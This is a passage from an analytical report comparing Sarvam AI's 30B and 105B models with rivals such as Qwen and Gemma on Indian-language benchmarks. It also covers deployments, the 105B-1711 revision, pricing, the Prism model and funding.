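Publishing the prompts was a good response to this problem because it lets outsiders run the test with other models and another judge. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat have since done so, scoring each answer separately. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares NVIDIA's own models on the test's four dimensions. But developers can now also train on the prompts, which makes high scores from later models harder to trust.

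In August 2026, before those results appeared, Agarwal and Jain gave the evaluation of Indian-language models 0 out of 2 for independent verification. They also mistakenly described IndiVibe as a test of human preference, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. Gemini 3 picked the winners, and no published result shows how often Indian readers would have agreed.

### The MILU score

MILU avoids the problem of an unreliable judge because its questions are multiple-choice. They come from Indian examinations and cover ten Indian languages as well as English. Sarvam AI reports these scores in its model card:

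| Model | MILU |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 82.6 |
| **Sarvam 30B** | **76.8** |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 75.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 69.9 |
| Gemma 27B | 69.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 64.8 |

Sarvam 30B ranks second of eight models on MILU, higher than it usually ranks in the company's English tables. But it gets 23.2% of the questions wrong, a third more than Qwen's 17.4%. Qwen is similar in size, so this result counts against Sarvam's claim to lead models of similar size in Indian languages. Sarvam published no MILU score for the 105B.

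NVIDIA and AI4Bharat checked MILU for faulty questions, removing 3,567, most of them incomplete, and repairing another 751. Sarvam 30B and two Gemma models each scored about 1.5 points higher on the corrected version. If Qwen's score rose by a similar amount, its lead would stay almost the same.

Sarvam 30B's second place on MILU is compatible with its high win rate on IndiVibe, even if Qwen was one of the opponents. MILU requires a model to understand a question and choose the right option, but not to write Hindi or handle romanized text. Qwen could therefore answer more questions correctly while Sarvam 30B writes more natural replies. Writing quality may matter more for a voice assistant that looks up its facts in a company database. Qwen looks like the better choice for a student revising for an exam, since it scored higher on MILU in Sarvam's own figures.

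## What outside testers found in Indian languages

In October 2026 NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat published the broadest outside comparison of Sarvam's models in Indian languages, as part of *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*. They ran ten open-weight models on the same tests with the same software. Sarvam 30B beat Qwen3-30B in most mathematics tests, one programming test and a rerun of Sarvam's own chat test, but did much worse at translation and following instructions. A newer version of Sarvam 105B was among the three strongest models overall, but trailed Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B on most tests. University researchers have run several narrower tests, and Sarvam's models mostly do less well in those.

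### How NVIDIA and AI4Bharat made the tests

Some of the tests, such as MILU and IndiVibe, already existed in Indian languages. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat made others by translating English benchmarks. A language model translated each question together with its answer options, following instructions written for that benchmark. A model acting as judge then listed the errors in each translation and scored it out of 100. On the first attempt, 89.8% of the translations reached the pass mark of 98. For the rest, a model rewrote only the passages the judge had flagged, and just under half of these translations then passed.

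Native speakers read every question that still failed and a random 20% of those that passed. They judged 73.1% of the passing sample valid. The researchers put the speakers' corrections into the final tests, but nobody read the other 80% of the questions that passed. If 26.9% of those are also faulty, about 21.5% of all the questions that passed (0.8 × 26.9%) still contain an error.

Many of these errors probably leave the answer unchanged, since the most common kinds included English terms left untranslated or merely respelled. Gemma 4 31B got 97.8% of the answers right on the translated MATH-500, so bad translation can have made very few of those questions unanswerable. The remaining errors affect all ten models, so the tests are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how good any one of them is.

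The researchers also repaired existing tests. IndicIFEval checks whether a reply obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as how often to use a certain letter. When the letter was outside the Latin alphabet, the original checking code replaced it with a random Latin one and so checked for the wrong letter. They fixed 379 such cases, and another 2,171 in which the code did not enforce a condition at all.

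Neither organisation is disinterested. NVIDIA helped build Sarvam's models and has invested in the company, but it also makes the Nemotron models, three of which are among the ten compared. Sarvam's two founders came from AI4Bharat, and in 2023 they co-wrote a translation paper with three contributors to this study. The results don't consistently favour either NVIDIA or Sarvam. NVIDIA's largest model leads in mathematics, science, knowledge and programming, but its model the size of Sarvam 30B comes last on AIME, MATH-500 and MILU. Google's models lead most of the chat tests.

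### Sarvam 30B against Qwen3-30B

Qwen3-30B is the only model from Sarvam's launch comparison that also appears in this study. These are the results outside open-ended chat:

| Test in Indian languages | Sarvam 30B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, four attempts | 90.8 | 79.4 |
| MATH-500 | 95.5 | 92.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 93.3 | 79.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.7 | 58.5 |
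| JEE Bench, mathematics | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| JEE Bench, physics | 63.5 | 74.4 |
| JEE Bench, chemistry | 55.6 | 71.8 |
| MILU 1.5 (corrected version) | 74.7 | 78.7 |
| IndicIFEval, every instruction obeyed | 45.5 | 66.7 |
| WMT24++ (translation) | 16.4 | 40.1 |

The AIME result is the best evidence for Sarvam 30B in this table. The competition took place in 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff of June 2025, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. But the test had only 30 problems, each in twelve languages, and the 11-point lead amounts to between three and four problems.

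Several of these figures agree with the company's. On MATH-500, the 30B scored only 1.5 points lower in Indian languages than the 97.0 Sarvam reported in English. Sarvam's table also put Qwen ahead on MILU, by 5.8 points compared with 4.1 in the outside tests. The drop was larger on GPQA Diamond, from the company's 66.5 in English to 59.7 in Indian languages.

Qwen scores higher than Sarvam 30B on MATH-500 and HumanEval in Sarvam's English table, but lower on both in NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's Indian-language tests. This suggests that Sarvam 30B loses less of its ability than Qwen does when the language changes. However, the two comparisons may use different Qwen models, because Sarvam used the July 2025 version and NVIDIA and AI4Bharat do not specify theirs. If theirs was older and weaker, Sarvam 30B might lose some of its leads against the newer version, and would probably fall further behind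 where it already trails.

The study also allows a comparison between Sarvam 30B and another Indian model of the same size, Evon from Gnani.ai. Such comparisons are rare because, as Agarwal and Jain point out, Indian developers mostly publish results on different tests. Evon scores higher than Sarvam 30B on MILU (80.0 against 74.7) and GPQA Diamond (64.4 against 59.7). Sarvam 30B scores higher on AIME, MATH-500 and HumanEval, and its score for usefulness on IndiVibe is almost three times Evon's.

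### Can Sarvam 30B really not translate?

A score of 16.4 on WMT24++ is so low that it needs an explanation. The measure, chrF, compares short strings of characters in the model's reply with those in a human translation. Precision (P) is the share of the reply's strings that also occur in the human translation, and recall (R) is the share of the human translation's strings that occur in the reply. The usual formula gives recall more weight:

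chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

The newer version of Sarvam 105B scores 48.0, the score a model gets if precision and recall are both 0.48. If Sarvam 30B translated equally well but surrounded each translation with nine times as much other text, such as reasoning or explanations, its recall would still be 0.48, but its precision would fall to about 0.05 and its score to 17. If it translated equally well but returned nothing for two-thirds of the sentences, its score would be about 16.

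Other results in the study make a problem of this kind likely. In the conversational part of another translation test, IN22, Sarvam 30B scores only 12.2 when translating from Indian languages into English, while no other model scores below 40. But Sarvam 30B can certainly write English, and it must understand the Indian languages fairly well, because it solves 95.5% of the MATH-500 problems in them.

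When translating into English, Sarvam 30B also scores 22 points lower on the conversational part of IN22 than on the general part, while the other nine models score 4 to 7 points lower. Unwanted text in its output could explain the larger drop, since conversational sentences are usually shorter and the same amount of extra text would lower their scores more. The model's poor result on strict instructions is consistent with this explanation, because a translator has to return only the translation.

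Another model's results show that this test software can produce misleadingly low scores. Meta's Muse Glimmer gets 82.9 on GPQA Diamond, which includes graduate-level chemistry, but only 15.2 on the chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The software probably failed to find many of the model's answers.

Unsuitable output or settings therefore explain Sarvam 30B's translation scores better than an inability to translate. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat do not give a cause, but they have released the test code, so outsiders could probably settle the question by reading a few dozen of the model's replies. Developers who need translations should first check the output in their own software, because a model that can translate correctly but doesn't return the translation cleanly is of little use to them.

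### Chat tests with opposite results

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also reran IndiVibe, Sarvam's own chat benchmark. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash to score each answer separately rather than pick the better of two. They also used it to score answers on Indian-language versions of Arena Hard and AlpacaEval, two standard chat tests that use a much smaller scale.

| Measure | Sarvam 105B, newer version | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | Sarvam 30B | Qwen3-30B |
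|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiVibe, usefulness | 83.0 | 77.6 | 72.1 | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| IndiVibe, fluency | 80.1 | 80.3 | 74.4 | 60.6 | 31.9 |
| IndiVibe, language and script | 79.7 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 30.0 |
| IndiVibe, verbosity | 83.1 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 32.0 |
| AlpacaEval, usefulness | 4.12 | 4.90 | 4.88 | 3.01 | 3.53 |
| AlpacaEval, language quality | 3.64 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 2.88 | 3.45 |
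| Arena Hard, correctness | 3.13 | 3.77 | 3.67 | 1.94 | 2.32 |
| Arena Hard, language quality | 3.34 | 3.96 | 3.93 | 2.51 | 2.49 |

On IndiVibe, Sarvam 30B scores about twice as high as Qwen on every measure. This supports the company's result and, unlike Sarvam's own averages, is a comparison with a named model. But Qwen is ahead on seven of the eight measures in the other two tests, including those left out of the table. Sarvam 105B beats Gemma 4 31B on three of the four IndiVibe measures but trails it on all eight measures in the other tests.

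The same model was the judge throughout, so a change of judge can't explain the reversal. The prompts are a more likely explanation. Half of IndiVibe's prompts are romanized, and many are in small languages in which rival models are weak.

In a training experiment from the same study, researchers trained one model on Malayalam in its native script and another on a mixture that included romanized Malayalam, then tested both on school mathematics problems written in Latin letters. The first solved 30.1% and the second 73.1%. The training mixtures also differed in other ways, so romanized text may not account for the whole difference. In a separate experiment with several languages, replacing some native-script text with romanized text changed scores on native-script tests by no more than 0.6 points. A model can therefore be much better at romanized text without being any better at native script.

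A less flattering explanation is that Sarvam tuned its models, deliberately or not, to a test it wrote itself. Separate scores for native-script and romanized prompts would help decide between these explanations. If Sarvam led only on the romanized prompts, its training on such text would be the likely cause. An equally large lead on the native-script prompts would be hard to reconcile with the other two chat tests.

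### The newer Sarvam 105B against Gemma 4

This study tested a Sarvam 105B checkpoint labelled 1026, presumably for October 2026, not the original release. Its scores can help someone choose a model now, but they can't confirm or refute what Sarvam claimed in March.

| Test in Indian languages | Sarvam 105B, newer version | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, four attempts | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| MATH-500 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
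| GPQA Diamond | 72.5 | 84.4 |
| JEE Bench, physics | 66.6 | 90.9 |
| MILU 1.5 | 84.4 | 87.6 |
| HumanEval | 97.2 | 99.7 |
| IndicIFEval, every instruction obeyed | 82.9 | 85.0 |
| WMT24++ | 48.0 | 50.8 |
| Indic Translation Bench, from English | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| Indic Translation Bench, into English | 68.5 | 64.4 |

Sarvam 105B is ahead on five of the study's 33 measures, level on one and behind on 27. The five are three IndiVibe measures and both directions of Indic Translation Bench, where a judge scores the translations. On that test, Sarvam 105B scores highest of all ten models for translation into Indian languages, by more than 20 points. It trails Gemma 4 31B on the tests that use chrF and its variant chrF++, though by only 1.6 to 5.3 points. The two kinds of test can rank the same models differently because chrF penalises a good translation that is worded differently from the reference,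 while a judge can accept it.

Gemma 4 31B has less than a third as many parameters as Sarvam 105B, but it uses all of them for every token, so it does about three times as much computation. The comparison with Gemma 4 26B is worse for Sarvam. Like Sarvam 105B, that model is a mixture of experts, and it beats Sarvam 105B on 25 of the 32 measures for which both have scores while activating only about 4 billion parameters per token. Sarvam could not have included either Gemma model in its March tables, because Gemma 4 came out later.

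NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also averaged the scores across all tasks, giving each kind of task equal weight. Gemma 4 31B, Sarvam 105B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super scored highest. The results support the researchers' conclusion that models specialised in Indian languages are competitive on some tasks but "do not consistently outperform broadly multilingual models". They also suggest that Sarvam improved the 105B's instruction following and translation enough to compete with Google's models, regardless of how well the 30B performs.

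### Facts about India

*L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used 3,471 questions on subjects such as Indian history, law, culture and sport to test whether an Indian model answers more accurately than a foreign one. The researchers work at the Pune Institute of Computer Technology, L3Cube Labs and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions from Indian textbooks and exam guides, and human reviewers then removed 20% to 25% of them. Each answer is one to five words long, such as "Durand Cup" for India's oldest football tournament.

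| Correct answers (%) | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | 48.7 | 40.7 | 38.6 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.2 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 60.7 |

Gemma 4 31B outscores Sarvam 30B in English and in all nine Indian languages tested. In English, Sarvam 30B scores nearly as high in science and political science but about 21 points lower in both art and culture, where an Indian model should have had an advantage.

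The drop from English to Hindi is even stronger evidence against the claim that Sarvam leads in Indian languages. Sarvam 30B gave about 350 fewer correct answers in Hindi than in English on the same questions. Some of the gap may come from translation errors or from answers in the wrong language, which the judge marked as incorrect. But Gemma 4 31B did better in Hindi than in English with the same translations and marking rule.

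The test might favour Google's models, because Google made both the judge, Gemma 3 12B, and the model that wrote the questions. The researchers checked for this in English by counting only replies that contained the exact reference answer, and Gemma 4 31B still led, 37.3% to 27.7%. They did not repeat the check in Indian languages.

Some of Gemma's published scores also don't match a whole number of correct answers. In Telugu, for instance, it has 68.5% on the 233 art questions, but 159 correct answers would give 68.2% and 160 would give 68.7%. Its art scores in the five other languages left out of the table have the same problem, but those in Hindi, Gujarati and Marathi don't. The researchers may have excluded some questions or estimated some scores.

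NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran the same benchmark and got similar results. Sarvam 30B averaged about 36.6 in Indian languages, and Gemma 4 31B averaged about 61.8. Raviraj Joshi contributed to both studies, so they are not fully independent. In the NVIDIA run, Sarvam 30B was slightly ahead of Qwen3-30B, which scored 34.2. Sarvam 30B's knowledge of India is therefore poor compared with Gemma 4's, but not compared with that of every model its size.

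These results help explain why the ranking changes so much from test to test. A model that has learned to solve equations can do so in almost any language it can read, and the strongest models' MATH-500 scores vary by only about three points across twelve Indian languages. Facts transfer less reliably, because the model has to connect a Hindi question with something that may have appeared only in English in its training data. Sarvam's reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics, programming and science, so its models do relatively well on tests of reasoning and less well on tests of recall.

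### Turning questions into database queries

Dawar, Karanth and colleagues (2026), in *IndicDBBench*, tested the more practical skill of translating questions into SQL, the language that programs use to query databases. One of them is an independent researcher, and the others work at BITS Pilani and IIIT Delhi. They built 20 databases from Indian public data on subjects such as farming and health. To find which districts of Chhattisgarh had a rice yield above 828.55 kilograms per hectare in 1970, for example, the model has to combine three tables, for places, crops and years. If the question is in Hindi, it also has to match the Hindi words with English table names and entries. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query.

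The researchers tested Sarvam 105B on a sample of 500 questions. They calculated the gap between each model's English score and its average score across Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu.

| Model | English | Range in five Indian languages | Average | Gap in points | Gap as a share of the English score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 20.0% | 11.0–15.0% | 13.0% | 7.0 | 35% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.2% | 26.6–34.6% | 30.6% | 18.6 | 38% |
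| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 42.6–46.0% | 44.3% | 6.5 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.2% | 44.8–49.8% | 48.1% | 6.1 | 11% |

Sarvam 105B had a smaller gap than Gemma 3 27B, 7.0 points against 18.6, mainly because its English score was so low. Both models lost more than a third of their English score when the question was in an Indian language, and Gemma 3 27B answered at least twice as many questions correctly as Sarvam 105B in all five languages. Sarvam 105B did little better in Hinglish, scoring 15.8% to Gemma 3 27B's 43.6%.

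The English score is low for a model that writes good short programs. Qwen3 8B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, solved 41.8% of the same questions in English when Dawar and colleagues gave it only the question and a description of the database. Sarvam 105B may have run out of space while reasoning, or returned its queries in a form the scoring program couldn't use, but the researchers don't break down its errors. Whatever the cause, it affects English too, so the result is better evidence of how well the model writes queries under these test conditions than of how well it handles Indian languages.

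### Meanings that are not stated

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand what a speaker implies. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin, had native speakers write 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, all presented in Latin letters. In one, a Tamil mother tells departing guests to "wet your hands and go", a conventional invitation to stay for a meal. Sarvam 105B took it for advice about hygiene, and the other four models also got it wrong. All five also misread a Punjabi speaker who talks of bathing in the Ganges once her daughter is married, which expresses relief at fulfilling a parent's duty, not a travel plan.

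Gemma 4 31B did best of the five models, ahead of Sarvam 105B. Every item here is romanized, so this result weakens the idea that Sarvam leads on IndiVibe simply because of romanized text. But the two benchmarks test different skills. Singh and colleagues also limited replies to 128 tokens, which could have cut Sarvam off before it reached its answer unless they had switched its reasoning off.

### The smallest languages

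Sarvam's models could have their largest advantage in languages with little text online. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests eleven such languages with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions from the exam that India uses to select university teachers. The researchers work at the Indian Institute of Management Indore and at BharatGen, which competes with Sarvam and also receives IndiaAI Mission support.

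Agarwal and Jain list IndicParam as an evaluation that covers Sarvam 30B. However, the December 2025 paper appeared before the model's release, and none of the 20 models in it is from Sarvam. It does show how much room rivals have left:

| Correct answers (%) | Bodo | Santali | Konkani | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.9 | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.9 | 35.9 | 28.3 | 43.5 |
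| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.3 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1 | 52.9 | 48.4 | 55.7 |

Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. The three open models score barely above that in Bodo. Maheshwari and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning and set GPT-OSS to its lowest reasoning level, so both might do somewhat better under normal conditions. The main difficulty is probably a lack of text. FineWeb2, a large public collection of web pages, contains 1.5 billion words of Marathi but only 0.8 million each of Bodo and Santali.

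Sarvam says its models support both languages, and its tokenizer handles Santali far more efficiently than most tokenizers do. It is still unclear whether the models also understand these languages better than their rivals do, because the published IndiVibe scores are averages over all 22 languages. Running Sarvam 30B and 105B on IndicParam would be a cheap way to find out, and it doesn't require an LLM judge.

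## How the models have been used, priced and revised

Sarvam used both models in its own products from their release. The 30B ran Samvaad, a platform for telephone and chat agents, and the 105B ran Indus, an AI assistant. Sarvam withdrew the 30B from its hosted service in July 2026. On 22 November it released Sarvam-105B-1711, a revision of the larger model that scores far higher than the original in Sarvam's own tests.

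### Who uses Samvaad and Indus

Banks, insurers and public bodies use Samvaad to automate conversations about loans, renewals or late payments. On a call, Sarvam's speech-recognition model turns the customer's words into text, its language model writes a reply, and its speech model reads the reply aloud.

Tata Capital, an Indian lender, uses the platform for its consumer loans. According to Sarvam AI's *Tata Capital scales multilingual voice AI to elevate customer experience*, the lender wanted to talk to more customers, including those who mix languages, without a matching rise in costs. Sarvam AI says in its company overview that the system tripled "customer engagement", but this is hard to interpret without knowing what Tata Capital counted or what it did before.

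SBI Life, one of India's largest life insurers, gave more than 350,000 sales agents a WhatsApp assistant that answers product questions and calculates premiums in 11 languages, according to a Sarvam AI case study. When the two companies announced their partnership in February, Business Today (2026) reported that the deployment was expected to reach more than 80 million customers. In the case study, Sarvam AI reports that the insurer's AI now serves 80 million customers. Forecasts rarely match results so closely, so the figure is probably the size of SBI Life's customer base rather than the number of people who have used the system. Similarly, 350,000 agents have access to the assistant, but fewer may use it.

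The agriculture ministry's figure is more concrete: an agent made more than 50,000 calls to collect farmers' opinions of a training programme in Maharashtra. The National Health Authority also takes part in a Samvaad programme called Listen at Scale, and Sarvam AI says AI4Bharat will study the results. The study could produce better evidence than customer testimonials, although Sarvam's founders came from AI4Bharat.

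Sarvam's overview puts total conversations at more than 62 million in one place and more than 100 million in another. Neither total is dated, so they don't show how many conversations ran on the 2026 models. The overview also still lists the company's funding as $41 million, which predates a much larger round in June.

Less is public about Indus. It began as a limited beta running on Sarvam 105B, according to The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta*, and Sarvam's overview doesn't give user numbers for it.

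### What adoption can prove

The system's use by large customers shows that it works well enough as a whole for routine jobs, because a lender would soon notice if its agent misunderstood most callers or gave the wrong payment date. Benchmarks don't test this kind of reliability, which depends on phone lines, accents and background noise as well as on the language model.

Adoption is much weaker evidence that Sarvam's language models are better than Qwen or Gemma. A bank may choose Sarvam because its data stays in India, because the speech recognition is good, or because Sarvam's engineers help set up the service. A survey of farmers follows a script, so even a fairly weak language model might be good enough to conduct it.

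A fair test would send calls at random to two agents that differ only in their language model, then compare how many callers got what they needed. Sarvam AI's changelog describes a similar tool, already available to customers, that splits outgoing calls among two to five versions of an agent, for example to try out a new greeting. Such a trial comparing Sarvam 105B with Gemma would provide better evidence than any number of conversations.

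Hugging Face's monthly download counts for each model have similar limits, because automated systems can fetch the same files many times, and someone who downloads a model may try it once and delete it.

### The 30B leaves the hosted service

Sarvam changed how it offered the models before it changed the models themselves. In May it retired the versions with short context windows (16,000 tokens for the 30B and 32,000 for the 105B) and gave all customers the full 64,000 and 128,000 (Sarvam AI, 2026). In June it withdrew Sarvam-M (Sarvam AI, 2026). A month later it withdrew the 30B and told customers to move to the 105B, which it called the only supported Sarvam chat model (Sarvam AI, 2026).

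Sarvam AI offered the 30B as a hosted product for about four months. Customers can no longer use it through the service, but anyone can still download and run it. Sarvam had described it as the model for real-time conversation, and the 105B now seems to fill that role. The company offers a version of the 105B for voice agents, with a 32,000-token context window and reasoning permanently off to avoid keeping callers waiting.

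The 105B uses about four times as many active parameters per token as the 30B, so it costs more to run. Sarvam presumably decided that better answers, or the convenience of maintaining one model, justified the extra cost. In either case, the 30B's efficiency seems to have been less of a commercial advantage than the March release implied.

Also in July, Sarvam opened its voice-agent platform to the public. Until then, the platform had mainly served large customers and had a waiting list, according to cioNetworks' *Sarvam AI Plans Public Rollout of Voice AI Platform Samvaad* (2026).

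### Sarvam-105B-1711

The number in the name probably stands for 17 November. Sarvam reports large gains over the original release. 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*, a Taiwanese news report, gives the main figures:

| | Original 105B | 105B-1711 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight conversational-agent tests | 42.6 | 73.9 |
| Indian-language measure | 30.1 | 79.1 |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | 160,000 tokens |

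The model card notes that these scores come from internal tests and not from independent checks in banks, call centres or government offices.

The eight tests cover instruction following, chat, tool use and Indian languages. If the Indian-language measure is one of the eight, the average score on the other seven rose from 44.4 to 73.2, so the improvement goes well beyond Indian languages.

Sarvam presents the new model as a match for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model from Google's cheaper line. *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kumar calling it "one of the best Flash-Lite class models, open or closed". *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* (Kanchwala) cites an X user's post that puts Gemini at 74.0 on the eight tests and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 66.3. Sarvam's 73.9 is effectively a tie with Gemini, at least on these tests, which Sarvam selected.

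At the February launch, Kumar compared the 105B with Google's larger Flash models. The new comparison is with a cheaper line but a newer generation, so the claim isn't necessarily more modest.

#### Running it on one graphics card

Sarvam also published a 65-gigabyte compressed version that fits on one Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. The model's 106 billion parameters take 212 gigabytes at two bytes each, which would require at least three such cards. Sarvam's earlier 8-bit compressed version of the original model needs about 106 gigabytes, which is also too much for one card.

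The new version uses NVFP4, a format that stores each parameter in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 parameters. That averages 4.5 bits per parameter, or about 60 gigabytes for the whole model. Sarvam probably kept some sensitive parts at higher precision, which would account for the rest.

The card has about 31 gigabytes left for the KV cache and other software. If the attention design is unchanged, the cache for a full 160,000-token conversation takes 5.9 gigabytes. One card could hold about five conversations of that length, or around 200 of 4,000 tokens, though it might be too slow to serve that many people at once. A hospital or a district office could therefore realistically run the model on its own premises. Compression can lower quality, so buyers would do better to test the compressed version than to rely on scores for the full one.

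According to Kanchwala, Sarvam is also releasing instructions for running and training the model. These would help outsiders adapt it, and might give them some of the speed Sarvam gets from its own software.

### What the improvement implies about the original

The average rose from 42.6 to 73.9 in about eight months, which is welcome for users but raises doubts about the March claims. In March, Sarvam AI reported that the 105B scored 84.8 on IFEval, an English test of instruction following, and 68.3 on Tau2, a customer-service test. The new average also covers the skills tested there, yet the original model's average is far lower than either score.

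The eight tests may be harder. Sarvam may also have run them with reasoning off, as it would be in a voice agent. The March scores came from a model that could write thousands of tokens before it answered, and such a model can do much worse when it has to answer immediately. If Sarvam did turn reasoning off, the original was a decent reasoning model but a poor conversational one.

Outside evidence also points to real weaknesses. The original 105B trailed its rivals on Artificial Analysis' index, and the original 30B followed instructions poorly in tests by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat didn't test the original 105B, but Sarvam trained the two models in much the same way.

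Sarvam's Indian-language scores for the 105B are harder to reconcile. In March, it reported that the model won 90% of comparisons, but the same model scored 30.1 on Sarvam's later measure. Both can be true because a win rate depends on the rival models. The later measure may also penalise failures that the March test largely ignored, such as disobeying a precise instruction. Either way, the 90% was a poor guide for users to how much the model could still improve.

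The gain probably came from post-training. Sarvam calls the new version an update, lists the same parameter count and 12 trillion pre-training tokens as before, and would hardly have had time to pre-train a new model. If so, the original model had abilities from pre-training that its post-training failed to bring out. That would support Sarvam's claim that it can pre-train a sound model, but weaken the claim that the March release was already among the best of its class.

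Part of the rise may come from training towards these eight tests, so users with other needs may see a smaller gain. No one outside Sarvam appears to have published a score for 105B-1711. The closest version with outside scores is the October checkpoint, which was among the three strongest models in NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's comparison but trailed Gemma 4 31B on most tests.

Tata Capital and SBI Life were customers before November, so their experience is weak evidence about the revised model. Sarvam states in its documentation that the hosted 105B now runs on the 1711 weights but still quotes the March scores for mathematics, web search and Indian languages, which could mislead readers.

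The same documentation lists only English and the ten most widely spoken Indian languages as supported, but Sarvam's model descriptions on AI Kosh and Hugging Face refer to all 22 scheduled languages. A customer who needs one of the others, such as Santali or Bodo, would be safer treating the model's ability in it as untested.

### Prices

Sarvam AI's *Pricing* lists the models' July prices. Its *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* gives the prices just before Sarvam AI added the November update to the list. The company later changed those prices in the same document. The last column is based on three input tokens for every output token.

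| Rupees per million tokens | Input | Output | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B, July | 2.5 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Sarvam 105B, July | 4 | 16 | 7.0 |
| Sarvam 105B, November, old price | 15 | 60 | 26.3 |
| Sarvam 105B, November, new price | 10 | 25 | 13.8 |

The new price is about half the previous one but nearly twice what Sarvam charged for the 105B in July. It is an introductory offer that runs until the end of 2026.

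Press reports put Sarvam's new price at $0.15 per million tokens and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's at $0.85. Kanchwala gives $0.15 as the equivalent of Rs 25, but at 90 rupees to the dollar Rs 25 is about $0.28. The $0.15 matches the blended price in the table. If the Gemini figure is a similar blend, Sarvam is 5.7 times cheaper per token, as it claims, and would be about three times cheaper at its old prices. 葉 reports that the blended price fell by two-thirds from $0.44, but the published prices before the cut work out to a blended $0.29.

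The cost of an answer also depends on its length. If Sarvam's model wrote three times as many reasoning tokens as Gemini, its price advantage on output would shrink to a third. The tokenizer may lower Sarvam's relative cost for text in Indian scripts.

The language model makes up little of the cost of a voice agent. An agent that gives five replies a minute, using 3,600 input tokens and 50 output tokens for each, would use 18,000 input and 250 output tokens a minute, which cost about Rs 0.19 at the new price. Sarvam charges at least Rs 3 a minute for the complete voice service, so the language model accounts for at most about 6% of the bill. For a business choosing a voice agent, how well it understands callers therefore matters more than the price per token.

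### Prism

In November Sarvam also released Prism, a model built on the 105B that makes decisions instead of writing text. A program gives it a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and Prism returns a probability for each answer. For example, given the transcript of a call about a late payment, it might return a 92% probability that the customer agreed to pay. The business could have a person check every case below 80%.

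Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time* reports that Prism has a response time of 44 milliseconds and a benchmark score of 71.8. A chat model that takes 15 milliseconds per token would generate about three tokens in that time. Prism is faster because it doesn't generate an answer token by token.

Sarvam AI's *Models* calls Prism a "System-1" model, after the psychologists' term for quick, intuitive judgement. Prism costs Rs 4 per million input tokens, and output is free. Three short questions about a 1,000-token text cost less than half a paisa because Sarvam charges for the text only once. The probabilities Prism gives with its answers are useful only if they are accurate. For example, about nine in ten of the answers it rates at 90% should be right. Businesses can check this on a few hundred of their own past cases.

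### New money and a larger model

In June 2026 Sarvam raised $234 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in a round led by the Indian technology-services company HCLTech. The amount raised was more than 20 times the reported government subsidy for training the two models. Investors were showing confidence in the company's prospects, which include government contracts and voice services, so the investment is only indirect evidence of the models' quality.

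The following month Sarvam announced a model with more than a trillion parameters, again trained from scratch in India. Kanchwala writes in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company promised to price it at a fifth of what global rivals charge. The model was not on Sarvam's list of available models in early December.

The new funding makes the plan believable. If the model activates 32 billion parameters per token, as Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 does, and Sarvam trains it on 20 trillion tokens, pre-training would take about 3.8 × 10^24 operations (6 × 32 billion × 20 trillion), four times as many as Sarvam 30B and 105B together. If the whole project also cost four times the Rs 246.71 crore for those two, it would come to about $110 million, just under half of what Sarvam raised. A longer training run or more active parameters could easily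 double the cost, and the company has other uses for its money.

Sarvam is also building up its sales operation. In November it hired Sashikumar Sreedharan, a former head of Google Cloud in India, as president and chief business officer. Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) describes this as a shift in priorities and argues that turning research into a lasting business will be the harder test.

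### The dispute over Token Factory

Critics saw a bigger shift in Token Factory, Sarvam's hosting service, and some argued that the company was straying from its founding purpose of building Indian models. The prices and features of the main models on the service help explain why customers might want the foreign ones:

| Model | Developer | Input, Rs per million tokens | Output, Rs per million tokens | Context window | Accepts images |
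|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | 10 | 25 | 128,000 | No |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 13.5 | 45 | 1 million | Yes |
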